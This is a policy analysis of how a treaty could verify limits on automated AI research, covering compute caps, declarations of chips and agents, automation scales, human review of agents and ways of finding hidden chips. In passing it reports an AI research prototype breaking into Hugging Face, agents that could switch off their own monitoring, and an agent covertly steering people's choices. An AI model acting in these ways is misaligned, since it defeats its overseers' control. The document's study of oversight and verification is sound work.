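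Past discoveries suggest that compute limits would leave much AI research possible. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the computation used in the original papers behind 36 improvements in training methods that went into two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow a run 250 times that size without permission. If states had capped everyone at eight H100s, or at the computation used to train the 2019 model GPT-2, researchers could still have made about half of the 36 discoveries.

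A quarter of them needed almost no computation. These were mostly faster ways of doing the same calculation, which a researcher can test without training a whole model. Faster kernels are also in this group, so an agent could produce many of them and leave hardly any trace of experiments. But this kind of progress eventually runs out. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a kernel already runs at half of the chip's maximum efficiency, nobody can make it more than twice as fast.

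Barnett's figures probably understate how much computing power research needs. They leave out failed experiments and later checks that an idea still holds in a large model. The computing power needed was also growing about 2.5-fold a year, and on that trend a typical discovery that needs training would take about 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. But the researchers behind these discoveries had no reason to save computing power, and under a strict cap they would have looked for tests that used less. Barnett concludes that caps on computing alone are unlikely to dramatically slow the improvement of methods.

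### What limits on computing power still achieve

A discovery made with little computing power may still need a large training run before it is worth much. By one well-known estimate, ten years of progress in methods cut the computation needed for a given result 22,000-fold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gain could be as low as 20-fold for very small models. The switch from an older design to the transformer accounts for most of the improvement at the scale of 2023 models, so a discovery that needed only eight chips mainly benefited companies that could train on thousands. A ban on large training runs would not stop agents from finding the next transformer, but it would keep their company from getting the full benefit.

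A limit on computing power would not remove all of the benefit of automating AI research. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) lists several important methods that help even when computing power is very scarce. Companies can also improve a model they already have, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the extra training typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computation. Even a new flagship model doesn't have to come from the largest training run yet. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5.

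Thresholds also help a verifier decide where to look. Ansari considers them a useful first screen, and few organisations can train a model good enough to do serious research. Thresholds become less useful once such a model exists, because anyone who obtains a copy can run research agents without training their own.

A cap on the total number of chips does more than a threshold on single runs because it limits agents and experiments together. Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep 16 H100s undeclared. On the same assumptions as the 200-to-800-chip estimate, those chips could support 200 to 800 agents of the Navier–Stokes kind, and fewer once reading is included, with no chips left for experiments. If the agents stopped work for a week, the cluster could complete one training run of the largest size that the draft treaty allows without permission. The agents would still be a real research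 group, but a small one compared with Anthropic's 30,000 agents.

States could also give each company a computing budget for all its experiments combined. Barnett describes a version that limits a developer to a fixed number of operations per period, such as 10²¹ FLOP a month. Splitting research into small runs would not get a company around the limit, because every run would count toward it. Chan and colleagues think companies could fairly easily track how they divide their computing between activities, which an inspector would need to know. The inspector would still have to confirm that the chips reported as serving customers were doing so.

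Even an accurate count of experiments would measure the total amount of AI research, not how much of it was automated. A thousand small training runs look the same on the chips whether a person or an agent designed them. If experiments on that scale continued after a company said it had stopped AI research, an inspector would have good evidence that the claim was false. If the company said instead that people were still directing the research, the count could neither support nor refute that claim.

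## Declaring sites, models and research activity

A useful declaration would describe how a company organises its research as well as the machines it uses. A company that claims people still direct its research would have to specify which people, decisions and agents it means, and a count of chips doesn't include that information.

### What the declaration would contain

The physical entries are the easiest to specify. For each site, the state would give the location, the owner, the number and type of AI chips, their serial numbers and a plan of how the chips are connected.

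The list of models would have to cover every model in internal use, whether or not it was on sale. For each one, the company would give a fingerprint of the weights, the date training finished and the teams that use it. An inspector would need those dates to check a rule that bars new models from AI research for nine months. The OpenAI research prototype that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 would have belonged on this list, though no product catalogue would have listed it.

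The company would also declare how it used its computing power, in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). Chan and colleagues suggest separate entries for the stages of training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference (such as running research agents), and serving customers. Companies already track computing closely to control costs, so the main work would be sorting jobs into categories, and software could do much of that.

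Internal inference growing faster than inference for customers suggests more automation, since both might grow together if a company were simply getting bigger. But the ratio of internal to customer inference also rises when a company loses customers. Companies would be reluctant to share these figures, which reveal their total resources and how productively they use them. In 2024, many stopped publishing even how much computation their main training runs used.

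The company would also declare its agents' permissions, listing significant actions, such as changing production code, starting a training run or deploying a model, and the human approval each one needs. Companies have to make these choices anyway when they set up agents, so they would mostly just need to write them down. Chan and colleagues warn that practice may differ from the written rules, because managers grant exceptions easily or approve requests without much thought.

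Finally, the declaration would name the decisions that only people may make. Pistillo and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, suggest several, including approving an expensive training run, scaling up experiments, deploying a model inside the company and weakening the oversight of agents. Weakening oversight is easy to forget because it doesn't look like research, but an agent that could switch off its own monitoring could get around many of the other limits.

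### One month at an imaginary site

Suppose a company declares a site with 100,000 chips. A 30-day month has 720 hours, so the company has 72 million chip-hours to account for. The invented ledger below divides them by purpose.

| Use | Million chip-hours | What an inspector could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 30 | Invoices and the number of tokens sold |
| One large training run | 15 | The declared training computation of the new model |
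| Experiments started by agents | 10 | Records of which account started each job |
| Research agents | 5 | Logs of the agents' activity |
| Experiments started by staff | 4 | Records of which account started each job |
| Other staff use | 2 | Logs of staff use |
| Idle or under repair | 6 | Maintenance records |
| **Total** | **72** | **Chips counted on site, times 720 hours** |

The total is the easiest figure to reconcile. If the company left out its research agents, the other entries would add up to 67 million chip-hours instead of 72 million, and the inspector would ask about the missing 5 million. A company that wanted to cheat would be more likely to add those hours to the customer entry, because the total would still be 72 million and checking it would not reveal the false label.

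An inspector can check the training entry fairly well. The entry corresponds to 25,000 chips running for 25 days. If they are H100s at 40 per cent of full speed, they perform about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. If the company declares that its new model used half of that compute, it has to explain what the chips did for the rest of the time.

Customer use is harder to verify. Assume the site serves a model with 100 billion active parameters and its chips run at 10 per cent of full speed. Each chip then handles about 500 tokens a second, and 30 million chip-hours are enough for 54 trillion tokens. If the invoices cover only 40 trillion, nearly 8 million chip-hours are unexplained, which is more than the company declared for all its research agents. But the gap could be innocent, because the same invoices would account for all 30 million chip-hours if the chips ran at 7.4 per cent of full speed.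 The inspector would have to measure how fast the service runs to tell the difference.

The chip-hours declared for research agents are a poor guide to how many agents there are. Five million chip-hours would keep about 7,000 chips busy all month. On the assumptions used earlier for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort, those chips could support roughly 350,000 agents if the agents only wrote text, or 3,300 if they read a hundred tokens for every token they wrote. The company would therefore have to declare the number of agents separately.

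The division of experiments between agents and staff matters most for a rule on automation, but inspectors can't confirm it from any of the totals. An engineer can start a job under her own name after an agent has designed it. Inspectors would need the raw records behind the ledger to catch that.

### Grading the automation of a task

Two honest companies could still fill in the same form differently, because "automated" has no agreed meaning. The best attempt so far at a common scale is Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations by their tasks, and economists use it to study automation. Its tasks are far too broad for measuring the automation of AI research. One task listed for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers practically everything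 an AI researcher does.

Epoch AI instead divides AI research into six categories and more than sixty tasks, such as catching problems during a training run, and rates each task from 0 to 5. The table gives these levels, with invented examples for the training-run task.

| Level | What AI does | Example: watching a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing | An engineer reads the charts |
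| 1, marginal | Helps now and then, without changing how people work | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| 2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task while a person drives and reviews everything | AI writes a script that plots the errors |
| 3, collaborates | Does large parts under close direction | AI investigates each fault and the engineer decides what to do |
| 4, leads | Does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves | An agent watches the run and prepares a fix, which the engineer approves |
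| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | The agent fixes and restarts the run by itself |

Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective". The boundary between levels 3 and 4 would probably cause the most trouble in a treaty, because an engineer who clicks "yes" might be making a decision or merely approving one. The list also reflects how people do research now. Epoch AI points out that agents might skip some tasks, such as writing a memo to summarise results, and might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all.

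If a treaty limited the share of tasks at level 4 or above, a company could change its share by changing how it divides up the work. If AI leads 26 tasks out of 100 and the company splits ten of those into three each, AI leads 46 out of 120, or 38 per cent. Merging AI-led tasks would lower the share. The parties would therefore have to agree on the list of tasks before setting the limit.

### How an average can hide an automated line of research

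Even with a fixed list of tasks, an average can hide whether AI runs whole lines of research, which is what a rival most wants to know. Suppose a company has ten lines of research, each made up of ten tasks, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. If those 26 are spread evenly, people still do or direct at least seven tasks in every line. The average is also 26 per cent if AI leads all ten tasks in two lines and six tasks elsewhere, but then agents carry those two lines from idea to result while people only supervise.

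Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report a level of automation for each category of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. This seems the most useful single addition to a declaration, because a company could start to improve its models automatically in one area long before its average level across all tasks looked alarming.

An average can also barely change when something important happens. Chan and colleagues describe a company that has automated nearly everything, but one remaining task, such as setting the direction of research, holds back the rest. Automating that task would raise the average by a point or two but could dramatically speed up progress.

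### Measuring whether people still review and decide

Pistillo and colleagues use the word "handoff" for the gradual transfer of AI research to agents. They divide it into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. Agents have already taken over most of the work itself, so the proposed measures focus on review and decisions.

To test its review process, a company would plant flaws in its agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden back door, and report the share that got past both the monitoring software and the human reviewers. The US Transportation Security Administration similarly projects fake images of weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays. The company's results would probably overstate how well its review works, because people and models behave differently when a task looks like a test.

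Another measure is how long people take to remedy an agent's action. In one incident at OpenAI, monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Delays could be much longer in a crisis. Anthropic's staff review about 50 flagged transcripts a week, and at that rate 5,000 flags would take almost two years to clear.

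Companies would declare how much computing power agents can use on experiments without asking anyone. They would also plant bad proposals among those that people must decide on, and report how many the people rejected. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86 per cent of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting.

These tests would suit a domestic regulator better than a treaty. A company wouldn't let a rival state's inspectors plant back doors in its training code, so it would have to run the tests itself or with an auditor from its own country. The rival would have to trust the results, unless its inspectors could at least watch the tests and choose the samples.

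### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

The closest thing to a voluntary declaration is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates computing power. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. It was at level 3 or above in more than 90 per cent of the work, and at level 5 in none of the work Anthropic measured.

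The Chinese technology site IT之家 described how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its AI research in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's role in each one. This is a practical way to handle so many tasks, but a rival government that didn't want to rely on Claude's ratings could ask for a random sample of the tasks and have its own experts rate them.

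Human safety reviewers see little of the agents' activity. Software checked more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. From these numbers, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review between one in a million and one in two million transcripts. The estimate covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform and leaves out the agent output that engineers see in their ordinary work.

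Anthropic measured its allocation of computing power over a single week, 13 to 20 July. A treaty would need continuous figures, because a company that knew which week counted could move its research to a different week. Anthropic also says that safety research generally needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so the safety share of chip-hours is a poor measure of how much effort goes into safety.

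OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It reports that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. This is a useful start on a list of decisions reserved for people, but it describes current practice and doesn't commit the company to keeping it.

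OpenAI's figure rose from 3.1 agent workdays per human workday in September to 5.7 in November. An agent workday is eight hours of running time. Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that the measure does not count discoveries or successful experiments. Eight agents that each spend an hour failing at the same problem add one workday to the total.

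A second OpenAI report under the same title, from November, also tracks code changes, experiments and how researchers spend their time. Its results for agents are more uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours and 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference systems. Some researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents.

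The two companies' figures can't be compared. OpenAI uses Epoch AI's list of tasks but reports how often agents succeed, while Anthropic uses the levels but publishes only totals. An agent could succeed at a task 79 per cent of the time and still work at level 3 if a person directs each step. Neither company has said what result on any measure would make it slow down, and none of the measures tests whether staff understand the work, as Bodkin and colleagues observe.

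Some popular measures are also no longer informative. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged by November 2026, so that share can barely rise even if agents take over much more of the research. In December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) reported how well Anthropic's new models predict text, following OpenAI's example. This helps outsiders track the pace of progress but doesn't show whether people or agents did the research.

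A treaty with China would need the same entries from Chinese developers. Outsiders have been learning about those companies indirectly. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes how Epoch AI collected more than 1,600 job advertisements from six major Chinese firms and found that the firms were following distinct strategies. Job advertisements can show what a company wants to work on, but not how many AI agents it already uses or what those agents may do without permission.

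### What the law requires

Existing laws mostly require companies to describe how they manage risk, not how much of their research they have automated. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) comes closest to covering automation. It requires each large developer to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from "the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A company can comply without disclosing its chip-hours, automation levels or number of agents.

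New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires safety documents from large developers. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise to send safety and security reports on their models to the European Commission's AI Office. A report on a model is a poor substitute for one on a research programme because it describes what the company built but may leave out who built it.

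Several proposals would go further. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require safety frameworks nationally and give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers. Pistillo and colleagues note that existing and proposed rules still mostly don't require specific information about the handoff to agents. California's Government Operations Agency has recommended requiring companies to report automation levels, which would come much closer to a declaration. Pistillo and colleagues also propose that the US government's AI standards centre write a common reporting standard, and that companies' reports be independently checked.

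### Why a report to one government doesn't inform another

A rival state would learn little from even a perfect domestic reporting law. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies report their most sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps combined into industry-wide totals. This is sensible at home, where the aim is to inform officials without helping competitors. But a rival state wants to know about particular companies, and its own AI companies are among the competitors from whom the figures are meant to be kept.

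Companies withhold details of their AI research even from readers in their own countries. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that outside evaluators found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster.

If Washington passed its companies' reports to Beijing, Chinese officials would still have to consider who had checked them. Chan and colleagues warn that a company might understate its automation to avoid regulation. Its government might choose not to correct the error if the lower figure kept the country within a treaty limit. A secret government project might not appear in any company's report.

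Each state could keep its detailed ledger private and give the other only monthly totals and a cryptographic commitment, a short fingerprint of the ledger that would expose any later change. If inspectors later questioned an entry, the company would have to show them the same records it had fingerprinted. This would stop a company from altering its records after an accusation, but not from falsifying them from the start.

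The two sides would first need a common form for their declarations. The Institute for Progress wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them. Agreeing on what counts as a research agent, an experiment or a customer would be a modest task for those talks and wouldn't require either side to reveal any figures.

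## Checking that no computing power is left out of the declaration

A declaration contains only what a state chooses to enter. A verifier can find undeclared compute (AI chips left out of the declaration) by tracking chips from the factory and seeing which go missing, or by searching for buildings that might hold them. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking, because few factories make the chips and many small data centres can increasingly work together as one. But verifiers may have to search for chips that left the factory before tracking began.

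### Following chips from factory to site

Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only source of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. Auditors at existing chip plants could record each chip's serial number and follow it through testing, packaging and shipping to a declared site. If a plant refused auditors, the parties could require it to stop production.

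Inspectors visit the site to check that the declared chips are still there. Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips in one building and has secretly moved 1,000 of them. An inspector who checks 300 positions at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap. If the state moved only 100 chips, the chance falls to 26 per cent. Cameras can record removals between visits.

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The count showed that about 50,000 chips were missing but not where they were, and nobody has proved that they went to China.

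A state could also hide working chips by reporting them as broken. In a Microsoft trial of an undersea data centre, under 1 per cent of servers failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land. If AI chips fail at anything like the land rate, a state could hide several per cent of its stock this way, so inspectors would have to see the broken chips.

Location attestation would let a verifier check where chips are without visiting them. A trusted server sends a chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. The chip's owner can delay the reply to make it seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. CNAS, an American security think tank, wants chip designers to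 add a software version so that owners can prove their chips are not in China (CNAS 2025).

Checking a chip's location by having it answer a nearby server works for a single chip as well as for a hundred thousand, but it is too imprecise to distinguish a declared data centre from a warehouse across the road. Scher and Thiergart worry most that someone could extract the key that identifies a chip, put it in a cheap device near the server and move the real chip anywhere. A chip that stops answering might be hidden, broken or switched off.

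### Searching for sites

The other approach is to look for the buildings. AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a large site needs a lot of power and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings for sites that nobody has tried to disguise. Sizes are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power.

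| Site size (H100-equivalents) | Power | What satellites show | What electricity records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | A very large cooling plant; hard to miss | One of few customers this big |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers beside an unusually small building; usually detectable | A steady load, like those of 335 to 1,325 known data centres and many cryptocurrency mines |
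| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket; easily missed | One of several thousand data centres, or possibly tens of thousands |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | One of millions of mid-sized business customers |

The limit of about 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from a single test, in which an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. Intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images and more time. Aircraft can take closer pictures, but these show only the outside of the building, and a state can refuse to let the aircraft into its airspace.

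Satellites are also better at finding a data centre than at measuring its computing power. Epoch AI estimates a data centre's power use from the number and size of its cooling fans, and TechSpot reported that the result can be wrong by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn. An inspector relying on this method could therefore find the building and still not notice that half its chips were undeclared.

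Electricity records, by contrast, have to be handed over or stolen. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state could also put its data centre inside a power plant, where the load would never appear on a customer's bill. A suspicious load is a reason to visit a site but doesn't prove a violation, because many innocent sites also draw steady power day and night. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some using up to 500 megawatts.

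Outsiders have become much better at locating large AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described the first version of a public database, which covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 15 per cent of the world total at the time. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 per cent of the total. The researchers use satellite images, news, permits and company announcements, and most of these companies were not trying to hide their sites. Public sources still can't show where the other 56 per cent of the world's AI computing power is. That share isn't an estimate of hidden compute, because it includes many ordinary sites that Epoch AI hasn't catalogued.

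Establishing who owns the chips is easier. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to specific companies. Of the rest, 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million belonged to a mix of small and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

Procurement records can help reveal computing power that a state has left out of its declaration. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of documents published by the Chinese military and finds that the military is acquiring advanced American chips. Purchase records can reveal even small orders, but they don't show where the chips ended up. A government can also stop publishing such documents once it knows that foreigners read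 them.

The Institute for Progress wants US intelligence agencies to combine images and supply-chain records with human sources and intercepted communications, much as they already track nuclear material to support the IAEA. An intercepted message or an insider's tip could expose a site of any size, though a small site has fewer employees who might talk. Nobody outside the agencies knows how often this would work.

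### Hiding a large site

All the size limits above get worse when a state hides its chips. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined an extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents in 75 to 100 steel pods on the seabed. It would use 150 to 200 megawatts, but at a depth of 35 metres in most open coastal water, currents would spread the heat enough that infrared satellites couldn't distinguish it from natural variation. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away, but the microphones would usually have to be in the other state's territorial waters, where ships and wind farms make a similar noise.

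The verifier would have the best chance of detecting such a site during its construction. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the power cables the site needs. Repairs would also attract attention. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected problems interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, and many faults in such clusters need someone to unplug or clean a part. For these reasons, Teague and colleagues think it would be much easier to cheat in a disused mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building.

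Research agents would need less maintenance than a large training run, because they don't all depend on the same connections. If a server fails, the agents on it can restart on another one. A hidden site that ran only agents would therefore need fewer visits from repair crews, and the verifier would have fewer chances to see them.

### What Plan A would leave unfound

Plan A aims to have at least 98.5 per cent of a rival's chips in audited sites. According to Astral Codex Ten, both governments would order chip companies to sell only to licensed customers, and both would send auditors to the factories. They would find most existing chips in giant data centres and trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise Kokotajlo's view that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that states could declare.

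That may be too optimistic about China. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, and one dealer described companies ordering 200 or 300 chips at a time. Chips bought in such small lots could easily be in buildings that satellites would miss.

Outside estimates are also too imprecise to confirm that a state has declared 98.5 per cent of its chips. If China had about 2 million H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI's figures imply, it would be allowed to leave 30,000 undeclared. But the estimate for smuggled chips alone ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total from demand instead, and its result shifts by about 186,000 if the assumed share of chips in use changes by one percentage point. The parties would need a census that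 matched factory serial numbers against chips on site.

If they carried out that census on a future stock of 10 million H100-equivalents and met the target exactly, 1.5 per cent of the stock, or 150,000 H100-equivalents, would still be unaccounted for. By Epoch AI's estimates, that is more than OpenAI used to train GPT-4.5 and about a sixth of what it had for research and development at the end of 2025.

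A cheating state might give 50,000 of these to research agents and 100,000 to their experiments. At the most expensive of the Navier–Stokes estimates, 50,000 chips would support about 18,000 agents, compared with Anthropic's 30,000. At 40 per cent of full speed, the other chips would perform

100,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second) × (86,400 seconds) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day.

The 100,000 chips could run about 350 experiments of 10²² FLOP every day, or three or four of 10²⁴ FLOP, the size that a typical discovery would need by 2028 on Barnett's trend. An experiment of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy all the chips for 29 days. This would be a serious research programme, though it could run only about a dozen of the largest experiments a year.

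The state could also divide the chips among 30 sites. Each would hold 5,000 chips and use about 5 megawatts, making it too small for satellites to detect reliably. One such site could finish a 10²⁴ FLOP experiment in about six days. Only the largest training runs would require the state to bring the chips together or find a way to train across slow connections.

The AI Futures Project accepts that a state might hide this much computing power. It argues that the hidden project would be too slow to matter, because it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion while the open projects had far more. The hidden stock also couldn't grow much if auditors controlled the supply of new chips.

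How reassuring this is depends on whether computing power or ideas limit research, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates support opposite answers. Plan A would also publish the open projects' methods, which the hidden project could copy. And the open projects would be under a capability ceiling, so a rival could overtake them without matching their full speed. A verifier should treat the decade as a forecast and keep checking it, because a mistake would have such large consequences.

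### Why the remainder is hard to keep small

The easiest time to hide chips is before an agreement starts. A state that expects one can move chips out of known sites and claim it lost or sold them. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if the parties track every new chip, they only need to search for hidden ones once, at the start. But the Megaspeed gap equalled about 111,000 H100s in computing power, because most of the missing chips were thought to be newer, faster models. If all of them had reached one secret programme, they would have supplied about three-quarters of the 150,000 H100-equivalents in the example.

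Estimates of chip smuggling are uncertain because nobody knows how much goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had found between 10 and 80 per cent of diverted chips, then checked its result by separately estimating sales on China's grey market. The medians from the two methods, 530,000 and 700,000, agree fairly well, but both methods rely heavily on cases that somebody happened to discover.

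A country's declaration can miss a research programme that runs on rented computing, even if nobody hides a chip. A Chinese company might run its research agents in a Malaysian data centre where every serial number matches and every chip passes a location check. Epoch AI's smuggling figures, published in April 2026, exclude such arrangements, which were generally legal at the time. American developers also rent much of their computing. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, before SpaceX bought xAI, xAI was the only major specialist developer that owned most of the computing it used.

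A declaration has to list who uses the chips as well as who owns them, and countries that host data centres have to take part. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two would require computing providers to identify their customers, and only one would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement. Even an identified customer could be a shell company renting on behalf of someone else.

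American sales records, such as Nvidia's customer lists, don't cover Huawei chips made in Chinese factories. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan described China's effort to bring nearly every major part of the chip supply chain inside the country. American auditors would therefore need access to Chinese plants and their past production records, and China would need the same access to American and allied suppliers.

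Better methods would make any hidden stock of chips more useful each year. If the 22,000-fold gain over ten years continued at a steady rate, 150,000 hidden chips could, after three years, do work that would take about 3 million chips with today's methods. At the rate found for very small models, a 20-fold gain over ten years, they could do the work of about 370,000.

A treaty could require states to declare smaller clusters, but that would not make those clusters easier to find by satellite. Scher and colleagues already propose a threshold of 16 H100s, about 1/600 of the size at which satellites can reliably detect a cluster. Clusters between those two sizes would be illegal to hide but very difficult to find without chip records or a human source.

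## Telling training, inference and agent work apart from outside signals

Once inspectors have found a state's chips, they need to know what the chips are doing. Workload classification uses outside signals, such as power draw or network traffic, to infer what kind of job is running. It suits a treaty because inspectors don't have to read a company's code, weights or customer data. It distinguishes training from inference fairly well, but is much less reliable for telling whether inference serves customers or research agents.

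### Why training looks different from inference

In each step of training, a chip runs data forward through the model, works backward to find how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and inference doesn't need it (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). In a large run, thousands of chips go through these steps together and exchange their results each time. They draw less power while exchanging data than while computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, cite published measurements in which this cycle repeats about once a second and power drops by about 30 per cent during the exchange.

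Inference lacks the shared rhythm of training. The model processes a request in a short burst of heavy computation, then generates its answer one token at a time, at a pace limited mainly by the chip's memory. Requests arrive irregularly, and the serving software keeps adding new ones to the batch and removing finished ones.

Traffic between chips differs even more. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) reports that training traffic comes in regular on-off bursts. Copies of a model that serve different users, by contrast, don't need to exchange data. Inspectors would have to measure the network over which chips exchange training results, which *The Life of a Token* (2026) distinguishes from the one that carries incoming data and saved copies of the model. A meter on the second network would miss most of the traffic between chips.

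Training also takes more memory, because the chips must store update data alongside the weights. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from a company that develops verification tools, puts the difference at 6 to 10 times. The table summarises the signals, though its entries for research agents are expectations rather than measurements.

| Signal | Large training run | Inference for customers | Inference for research agents |
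|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw | Rises and falls across all chips together, about once a second | Varies irregularly with requests | Much the same as for customers |
| Traffic between chips | Very heavy, in regular bursts | Heavy only among the chips that share one copy of the model | Same as for customers |
| Memory use | Weights plus update data | Weights plus the text of current requests | Same, perhaps with longer texts |
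| Utilisation (how busy the chips are) | High and steady for weeks | Follows demand | Possibly high day and night |
| Traffic in and out of the site | Little, once the training data has arrived | Requests in, answers out | Little, if the agents' tools and experiments are on site |

### How well classifiers recognise training

The simplest approach uses data that cloud companies already collect for billing, as Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Governing Through the Cloud*. Seferis and Fist (2026) turned this into a rule in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, but didn't test it on real jobs. The rule sets thresholds for a job's total computation, its operations per second and the bandwidth between its servers. A job that reaches all three counts as training, and one that reaches only one or two counts as "potentially training". A developer can add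 fake activity to a training run but can't remove the computation it needs, so Seferis and Fist argue that the rule will detect a large run even if it is disguised.

The rule would also flag a lot of innocent work. Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ total operations, which a chatbot service running on 10,000 H100s at 10 per cent of full speed would pass in 12 days. They accept this because they prefer needless inspections to missed training runs. But if the rule flags every large AI service, it doesn't help an inspector choose which ones to inspect.

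Readings from the chips' own sensors are much more specific. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine such readings, including power, temperature and memory use, every second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. The runs covered training, inference and other work such as cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier, a program fitted to labelled examples, identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy and misclassified about 3 per cent of non-training work as training.

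Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and refitting the classifier. It averaged 95.2 per cent against kinds of disguise it hadn't been fitted to. It did worst when the disguise's designer had studied an earlier version of the classifier, catching between 43 and 87 per cent. Training spread over several chips was the hardest to hide, with at least 99.6 per cent detected, but the largest test used only eight chips.

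All these results assume that the readings are genuine. A state that owns the chips also controls the software that reports the readings, and could replay a recording of innocent work. Rahman and Tajdari's approach would therefore need tamper-resistant sensors and signed readings.

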